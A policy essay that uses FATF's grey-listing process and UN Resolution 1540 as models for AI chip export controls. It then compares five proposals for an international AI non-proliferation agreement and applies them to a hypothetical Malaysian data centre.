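The 1540 Committee (2025) reports that 185 of the UN's 193 members (96 per cent) had submitted at least one report by October 2025. This duty is easy to meet, because a government can simply describe what it intends to do. The committee's chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, told the Security Council in August 2025 that states had made considerable progress but that full implementation was still a long-term task, according to the United Nations.

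### How a state asks for help

A state that wants help works out what it needs, fills in a template and sends it to the committee's chair. It can also put the request in its national report or action plan. UNICRI (2024), a UN research institute on crime and justice, describes the committee as a "clearing house" that matches requests with offers, and counted 20 offers from international and regional organisations. The committee does not pay for the help, so a state gets it only if a donor chooses to provide it.

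It is hard to establish how often that happens. A match only puts a state in touch with a possible provider, and much of the help that states receive comes through programmes outside the committee, such as the American border security programme. In 2016 the Security Council urged the committee to match requests and offers more actively, which suggests that Council members were not satisfied with its matching.

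Written guidance has also been slow to arrive. The committee published its first technical guide on national export controls more than twenty years after the resolution required every state to have them. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, calls the guide a key milestone.

### The two scores

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also deals with both hostile and weak states, but it publishes lists of them. Its 40 members set standards for preventing money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Together with nine regional bodies, they evaluate countries well beyond FATF's membership.

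Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) describes the two sets of ratings that each country receives from evaluators from other countries. Technical compliance covers FATF's 40 recommendations and measures whether the country has the right laws, institutions and powers. Effectiveness covers 11 outcomes and measures whether the system works in practice, for instance whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The evaluators rate each outcome high, substantial, moderate or low. A country that passes a good law but never enforces it will therefore do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

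FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists the ratings that trigger a review. A country qualifies if it is non-compliant or only partially compliant on at least 20 recommendations, if at least six of its outcomes are rated low, or if at least nine are rated low or moderate, with at least two low. In FATF's *South Africa's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021), the country had three low outcomes and eight moderate ones, so it met the last test. Canada had five moderate outcomes and no low ones in its 2026 evaluation, which used a newer method.

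### The grey list and the black list

A country that fails its evaluation normally gets a year of observation to fix the problems, with help and without being publicly listed. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of experts drafts an action plan in consultation with the country's government. The government commits to the plan at a high political level, and FATF puts the country on its grey list. The country then reports regularly to the regional group. Once it has completed the plan, experts visit to check that the reforms are working, and FATF's members decide by consensus whether to remove it from the list, according to FATF (2025).

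The black list is for countries with the most serious deficiencies, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to transactions with Myanmar. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, it asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as refusing to let their banks open branches. FATF does not ask for extra checks or countermeasures against countries on the grey list.

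FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 places on the grey list in June. FATF removed four in October and added none, leaving 18. Six of these are also in the US arms-embargo group D:5: Haiti, Iraq, Lebanon, South Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. BIS groups Haiti with Iran and North Korea, but FATF does not, because Haiti agreed to a plan and has carried out parts of it.

### The October 2024 change

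FATF used to give priority for review to countries with at least $5 billion in financial assets, which included many poor ones. In October 2024 it changed the rules for its next round of evaluations (FATF, 2024). A country that fails its evaluation now gets priority if it is a FATF member, has a high income, or has financial assets above $10 billion. FATF will generally leave out countries the UN classes as least developed, unless it agrees that one poses a significant risk, in which case that country can have two years of observation instead of one. FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

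The old evaluations gave FATF little information about these countries beyond the fact that they were poor. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Because nearly all of these countries did badly, the results could not show which of them were making an effort. That month FATF's members also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports.

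The drawback is that a country left off the list may also lose the plan and the donor attention that comes with it. Criminals could also move their money to countries that FATF has decided not to watch. The exception for significant risks is meant to deal with this, but FATF can use it only for risks it has noticed.

### Mozambique's three years on the list

Evaluators visited Mozambique in late 2019. They found it non-compliant or only partially compliant on 30 of the 40 recommendations and rated it low on all 11 outcomes, according to the *5th Enhanced Follow-up Report & 3rd Request for Technical Compliance Re-Rating* (2025) by ESAAMLG, the regional body for eastern and southern Africa. FATF put the country on the grey list in October 2022 with a plan of 26 actions.

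The Mozambican cabinet approved a strategy for leaving the list two months later, and the prime minister chaired a committee to coordinate technical help. The European Union's *EU congratulates Mozambique on its removal from the FATF Grey List* (2025) says the EU co-chaired the committee. The EEAS's *EU Global Facility supports Mozambique’s final push toward FATF Grey List exit* says the EU also paid for experts who advised on tracing the real owners of companies and supervising gambling.

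In August 2023 Mozambique passed new laws on money laundering, terrorism and the proliferation of weapons. The Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss non-profit, advised on the reforms and trained about 150 investigators, prosecutors and judges with Swiss government money, according to its *Mozambique exits FATF grey list* (2025).

By May 2025 Mozambique's government said it had done what FATF asked, and FATF removed the country from its list that October. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) credits Mozambique with hiring more staff for its financial intelligence unit, giving supervisors enough money and showing that its police could investigate money laundering. South Africa left the list on the same day after completing a plan of 22 actions, which took 32 months according to its National Treasury's *South Africa exiting FATF greylist on 24 October 2025* (2025). South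 Africa had to show a sustained rise in investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering, which is more than FATF asked of Mozambique. FATF seems to have adjusted the plans to what each country could do. Removal therefore shows that a country has improved, but not that it is as safe as other countries.

### What the grey list costs

FATF tells banks not to cut off grey-listed countries, but banks may still check payments involving those countries more closely, which makes the payments slower and more expensive. Other authorities also copy the list. The European Commission put Mozambique on its own high-risk list in 2023 and removed it only in December 2025, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Removed From EU List of High-Risk Jurisdictions*.

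Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. For an economy of $20 billion, roughly the size of Mozambique's, that would be about $1.5 billion. Countries often join the list when they have other troubles that also scare off investors, so the effect of listing is hard to estimate.

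In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect using records of international bank payments. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change. It is also unclear how quickly the damage ends. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) warns that removal does not guarantee cheaper borrowing or more investment.

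Critics object that poor countries bear most of this cost, although rich financial centres handle much of the dirty money. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Tom Keatinge of the London think tank welcomed the 2024 change but also wanted higher standards for financial centres. The objection is fair, though FATF lists some rich places too. Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are on the grey list now, and Monaco was on it until October.

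### Whether listed countries reform

*Mozambique complies with measures to come off FATF grey list* (2025), from Mozambique's news agency AIM, reports that FATF had publicly identified 114 countries and territories by February 2025, and that 86 of them, about 75 per cent, had made the necessary reforms and left the process. But FATF both writes the reform plans and decides when a country has completed them, and some countries relapse. Panama left the grey list in 2016 and was back on it in 2019.

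The political scientist Julia Morse provides better evidence, because she compared listed countries with unlisted ones. She found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in the way FATF recommends, and that pressure from banks and investors helped explain this. Her finding mainly concerns laws, which a parliament can pass quickly. It is much harder to measure whether the police then catch more terrorist financiers.

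The grey list still has a practical advantage over the 1540 matrix, because a finance minister asking for money to hire investigators can tell the cabinet what refusing will cost.

### How a plan separates the unwilling from the unable

FATF offers a government a plan, time and access to help, then monitors its progress, so it does not have to decide in advance whether the government is unwilling or unable. Mozambique started with the worst possible effectiveness score, and nobody could have told from that alone whether its government cared, but it finished its plan in three years.

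Iran has had a FATF action plan since 2016 and has left most of it undone. In 2026 it created a way to receive foreign requests to freeze assets, so its officials can evidently carry out parts of the plan. FATF's main complaint is that Iranian law does not adequately criminalize terrorist financing, and it wants Iran to remove any exceptions. Iran has long distinguished terrorism from armed resistance to foreign occupation, so its government would call this a disagreement of principle. Whether or not that is right, training would not settle it.

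FATF has also distinguished between weak states. Haiti and South Sudan agreed to plans in June 2021, missed every deadline, and remain on the grey list. FATF recognised Haiti's political commitment and its efforts during a security crisis, but noted South Sudan's "limited progress" and asked the country to show a stronger commitment.

A missed deadline by itself is therefore weak evidence of unwillingness. Bulgaria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had also missed all their deadlines by October 2025, yet FATF removed both a year later. Vietnam's case is less clear. Its deadlines expired in May 2025, and FATF has given it until February 2027 to make tangible improvements before considering next steps, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

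The test can also give the wrong result for reasons outside a government's control. FATF decided in June 2014 that Syria and Yemen had completed their plans, but war kept FATF's experts from visiting to confirm the reforms. Both countries are still on the grey list twelve years later. Outsiders also learn little from the test if the promised help never comes, which is a particular weakness of Resolution 1540 because no donor has to answer a request.

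FATF applied the same test to the United Arab Emirates' banks. It put the country on the grey list in March 2022 with a plan that included stopping sanctions evasion, and it published an account of the country's reforms when it removed the listing in February 2024. BIS gave no comparable account of Emirati chip controls when it moved the country into A:5 in 2026.

### A plan for AI chips

A similar system for AI chips would start by giving each country two scores, one for its laws, such as whether data centres must declare their chips, and one for results, such as whether officials can find those chips and name the tenants. Countries that import only a few hundred chips could be left out, much as FATF now leaves out countries with small financial sectors. A large importer with poor scores would get a few months of observation, then a plan with deadlines.

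The plan below would suit a country with many data centres and a small export-control office. "Large" means more than about 758 H100s, which is BIS's limit on renting to Chinese companies.

| Action | Deadline | Help offered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an office to receive warnings about diversion | 1 month | None needed | It answers a test enquiry within two weeks |
| Require large data centres to declare chips, owners and tenants | 6 months | A model law and legal advice | The law is in force |
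| Hire and train 20 inspectors | 9 months | Salaries for five years | The inspectors are at work |
| Check servers chosen at random | 12 months | Foreign engineers on the first visits | The servers match the declarations |
| Investigate specific warnings and penalise proven diversion | 18 months | Help tracing foreign owners | Case files and penalties |

At $50,000 a year each, the inspectors would cost $5 million over five years. They would not need to check every server. If 5 per cent of the declared servers were missing, the chance of finding at least one gap in a random sample of 60 would be

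1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The sample would work only if the inspectors chose the servers themselves and checked serial numbers, since an operator could otherwise move the same machines from one building to the next. It would also miss undeclared chips. Electricity records would help find those, and the tenant declarations would deal with renting.

Some of the actions are much harder than others, which helps to show why a country has failed. Naming an office and answering a letter take almost no effort, so a government that does neither probably does not want to know where its chips are. Tracing a tenant through four shell companies is difficult even for a rich country, so failing to do it is much weaker evidence that a government is unwilling.

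BIS could limit the risk during those 18 months by licensing moderate quantities of chips and allowing more as the country completes each step. A government that rejected the plan, or failed to take the cheap actions after help had arrived, would face a presumption of denial. A government that completed it would come off the list. BIS already considers the quality of export controls when it reviews licences for the five countries on its diversion list, but with a plan, their governments would know how good those controls have to be.

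A plan based only on American rules would be harder to defend than FATF's, because FATF's members also submit to evaluation. In October 2026, the members adopted a new evaluation of the United States, which FATF will publish in December. The United States has had cases of chip smuggling, and under a plan like FATF's it would have to let foreign inspectors check servers in Virginia.

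## Proposals for an international AI non-proliferation agreement

Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluate one another's financial controls. No comparable body exists for AI, though researchers have proposed several since 2023. The proposals differ mainly in the danger they address, which largely determines which states each would press and which it would help. If the main danger is a terrorist with a stolen model, the states of concern are those that protect models poorly from theft. The concern shifts to states whose companies build the most capable systems, chiefly the United States and China, if the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control.

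### Certificates and chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The idea comes partly from aviation. A UN agency audits how well each government supervises its airlines, but it cannot punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if their government falls short of the UN standards. China and the European Union have related rules.

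A country would earn an AI certificate by holding developers on its territory to minimum safety standards, which governments have not yet agreed on. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. A member might have to enforce these bans to keep its certificate, which would remove the usual temptation to leave sanctions to other countries.

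The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine's motor. It is much easier for an airport to tell which country an airliner comes from. Most of the effect would probably come from the ban on selling chips.

For states unable to meet the standard on their own, the most useful part of the proposal is a monitoring service. A government with few inspectors could ask the organization to check companies for it, and so meet the standard before building its own agency. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems a state builds for its army or intelligence services.

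*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that relies only on controlling chip exports. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless it complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. These safeguards might include risk assessments before the largest training runs, protection for model weights and independent testing. The agreement could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies control the key steps in making the chips. A state outside the agreement would keep the chips it already had, but they would soon be out of date.

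Belfield would begin inspection with a registry of chips, which needs reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check chips at random, and the last registered holder would be responsible for any missing chips. Inspectors could also check the location of future chips by timing their replies to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if someone moved a chip from the Malaysian state of Johor to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Johor would take at least 38 milliseconds longer (2 × 3,800 ÷ 200). A country with few inspectors could run this check remotely.

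One proposal aims to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money. It expected the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the agreement, since both imported many chips without having effective rules for frontier AI. In 2026, the United States relaxed its controls on the UAE without publishing any test the country had to meet. If a leading member exempts friendly countries, that may threaten the agreement more than importers' resentment does.

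*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. Most states willing to accept all three duties could join. To check compliance, experts from a central organisation would inspect members, members would evaluate one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

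The states that gain most from AI would pay for the benefits, and recipients would help decide what those should be. O'Keefe suggests cash, training, subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, or computing power reserved for running them. He warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it was given. This is another reason to offer hosted models instead of weights. Training inspectors is also fairly safe, because their skills are of little use for building a dangerous model.

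### Agreements built around the United States and China

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published a different plan in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. In their plan, the great powers would deter one another from racing to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

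The great powers would also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes the three measures Hendrycks and his co-authors propose to do this: tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that could be misused, and building safeguards into models so that they don't help attackers. These measures are not meant to preserve one great power's lead over another.

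This plan sets no formal criteria for joining. A state that can sabotage its rivals' projects takes part in the deterrence, while a smaller state matters mainly as a place from which chips or weights might leak. The plan's three measures do not include money or training for governments that want to stop such leaks but lack the means.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes that the United States and China stop building more capable AI. Its draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would immediately constrain both countries, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train and many American models took more. Companies could keep using existing models.

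Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. BIS's limit on renting to Chinese companies is about 47 times higher. Suppose someone secretly trained a model on 16 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed:

16 × 989.4 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

Five years is a comfortable margin, but it would shrink as training methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, so after three years a single H100 could do more than 16 do today. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that would make AI more capable, though it admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that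 experts regularly revise a global limit on training.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern and fund MIRI's agreement. Either country could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Other members would register their large clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. In return, they could keep running AI under supervision. Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, and might impose sanctions on them. If one of those states began building superintelligence anyway, members could take stronger action to disrupt the work.

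Under the draft, AI development that is unauthorised and exceeds the training limits is also "assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If one breach could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, it is understandable that inspectors should not have to prove a motive first. But a government whose regulator overlooked a training run would initially face the same suspicion as one that ordered it. The draft's dispute process might clear the first government, though it would help if the treaty required judges to consider whether that government had the means to find the run.

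| Proposal | Entry test | Inspection | Penalty for staying out | Benefit of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | National oversight meets a safety standard | Audits of governments, and of companies on request | Import bans, perhaps no chips | Trade, monitoring help, safe AI technology |
| Belfield | Compliance with safeguards on frontier AI | Chip registry, random audits, later remote checks | No new advanced chips | Advanced chips, help with skills and computing power |
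| O'Keefe | Regulation, benefit-sharing and non-proliferation | Expert inspections and peer review | No frontier chips or models | Access to models, computing power, training or cash |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No formal test | Tracking of advanced chips | No membership to refuse, but rivals may sabotage a bid for dominance | Less risk of terrorist attack |
| MIRI | Limits on training and research | On-site inspectors, chip register, intelligence | No AI chips, sanctions, possible disruption | Supervised use of AI chips |

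### Malaysia under the five proposals

Malaysia is a middle-income country with one of the world's fastest-growing data-centre industries. Suppose a data centre in Johor has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese developer. Over twelve weeks the developer trains a model with about 2 × 10^24 operations, then publishes the weights. The trade ministry knows how many chips are in the building but has no staff who can tell how tenants use them.

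Under the proposal from Trager and colleagues, the problem would be the ministry, because Malaysia would need an authority able to supervise the model's developer if the model was capable enough to fall under the standard. Malaysia could ask the international organization to do the monitoring while it trained its own staff, and the Chinese company could stay. If Malaysia refused both to supervise the company and to let anyone else do so, its electronics exporters might lose customers, which would give them a strong reason to lobby the government.

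Belfield would also look at the ministry, but he reserves extra scrutiny for training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold several governments were using in 2024. This run is fifty times smaller and would probably escape attention. Malaysia would still need an approved system for larger runs before the data centre could buy the next generation of chips. The agency he proposes would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, including by helping with skills and computing power, so Malaysia could ask it for training.

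The Chinese tenant would be a bigger problem under Chips for Peace. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. If it didn't, Malaysia would have to help keep high-risk systems from Chinese companies, which could mean refusing to rent them large amounts of computing power. The shared benefits would have to be worth more than the lost rent, and O'Keefe acknowledges that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. Malaysia has already signed the treaty for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is one such offer.

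Hendrycks and his co-authors would have less reason to object to the tenant, because the non-proliferation half of their plan targets rogue actors rather than rival great powers. They would be more worried if the developer published the weights of a model that could help terrorists. Malaysia couldn't prevent that even if it tracked every chip in Johor, because the developer could publish from Shanghai.

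MIRI's treaty would forbid the training run, regardless of who rented the data centre or what happened to the weights. The data centre would be inspected but could still earn money by running existing models. The treaty would also restrict smaller projects. A Malaysian university with 100 H100s could pass 10^22 operations in about three days, and any run that large would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on the site. The draft allows exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology.

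Malaysia would probably prefer the certificate, because it comes with help and lets the country keep its customers. But if one of the other schemes controlled the supply of new chips, Malaysia would have little choice but to comply. That leverage depends on China not making enough good chips of its own, which is one reason O'Keefe thinks his coalition might eventually have to admit China.

### What inspectors could check today

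The stricter schemes need inspection methods that do not fully exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and finds that those most needed to verify compliance with a treaty are the least developed. These include on-chip meters that count operations and mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model.

Inspectors could already use a cloud company's billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Power use is less specific, since it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that analyses signs such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests. At that rate, it would mislabel 50 jobs a week in a data centre that ran 1,000. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when an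 operator tries to disguise the job.

Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated and so harder to control. MIRI plans to start with on-site inspectors. Certification could start sooner because national regulators can do much of the work with ordinary company records, but they would have to be honest, since a government could hide a project by leaving it out of its reports.

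### Spending the time on defences

Even perfect inspection of large data centres might not stop the misuse of AI for long. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, distinguishes between controlling the most advanced systems at any given time and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Only developers with enormous clusters can build the most advanced systems, but once one of them achieves a particular ability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until governments had to watch anyone with a large garden because soil contains traces of uranium.

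MIRI cites an estimate that an ability that first takes 10^26 operations would take 10^24 about four years later. Governments could respond by watching ever smaller clusters, but this would intrude on more people and catch fewer of the dangerous ones. Toner would use the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. Power companies could repair their systems and plan for an attack. Health ministries could monitor disease, stockpile protective equipment and invest in broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, while companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers.

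Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also obstructs beneficial uses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to phishing, card fraud or malicious DNA designs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear non-proliferation was very costly to enforce, even though there was a physical material to control.

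MIRI replies that defence may be too slow or too expensive. A biological weapon could be cheap to make and extremely hard to stop. Even if defenders could eventually secure every important computer, attackers might get the necessary AI first. Superintelligence could also produce weapons nobody has prepared for.

Open-weight models make the timing problem worse because attackers can download them instead of paying to train their own. The best open models are only months behind the best public closed ones, and a hospital may need longer than that to agree on a budget for new equipment. A rule delaying the release of the most dangerous weights by a year would therefore help defenders considerably.

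Toner agrees that limited delays are worthwhile, but she opposes trying to deny a capability indefinitely. She warns that defences could still fail if AI improves very fast. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, since people have no experience of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. Loss of control is MIRI's main concern, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. On misuse, Toner has the stronger argument over any period longer than a few years. But it does not refute the case for limiting the largest training runs, since those limits target the few developers who can afford such runs.

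Export controls draw attention to Malaysia because it has so many chips. If governments followed her advice, they would instead start by strengthening defences in countries whose hospitals, power grids and government computers are easy to attack, such as Costa Rica, whether or not those countries own any chips. Donors could support disease monitoring almost anywhere, as with flood warnings, but they would need to be more careful with tools that find software flaws.

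### The leading states as the main proliferators

Much of the spread that these agreements are meant to prevent comes from the United States and China. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and American developers have published weights too, including those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The American government has also licensed the export of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China. Malaysia could reasonably object to these two governments judging how well it guards its data centres.

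Supporters can point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal too, yet it probably slowed the spread of the bomb, so an unfair agreement may still make everyone safer. But a French warhead does not give anyone else a bomb, whereas a published model gives its abilities to anyone with the hardware to run it. And if the danger is loss of control, inspecting only data centres in Johor would miss the most capable systems, which are in American and Chinese laboratories. The objection to an unequal agreement is therefore about whether it would work, as well as whether it is fair.

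The objection that non-proliferation treats states unequally applies most strongly to the plan by Hendrycks et al. Smaller states would have to account for their chips, while only the fear of sabotage would restrain a great power from racing to superintelligence. Securing the weights of dangerous models would also restrict companies in the leading states, if their governments enforced it.

Belfield's agreement has a similar problem. Its members would have to meet the safeguards themselves, but he also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI in one large project. The same governments could end up writing the safeguards, controlling the chips and training the most powerful models. The certificate from Trager and colleagues would cover American companies as well as Malaysian ones, but not American or Chinese military AI. O'Keefe worries that governments will be lenient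 towards their national champions. Peer review might catch some of this leniency if smaller members were willing to criticise the country that supplied their chips.

MIRI's draft answers the objection best, because the United States would give up its lead and China its chance to catch up. But both countries would keep special privileges. Their council approves surprise inspections by consensus, which seems to let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The two could still check on each other with satellites and spies, but a country like Malaysia would have no such means of checking on them.

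The treaty that demands the most of the leading AI states is the one they are least likely to sign. MIRI admits that there is no political will for it yet and suggests starting with transparency and other confidence-building steps. The Manchester Compact might be one such step. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) and wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate it. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

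Disclosure and independent checks would fall most heavily on countries with frontier developers, so those countries would accept duties before imposing them on others. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as Brazil and Indonesia from BIS's diversion list. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are not members, so unless Britain invites them, they will not take part in negotiating rules that could later apply to their data centres.
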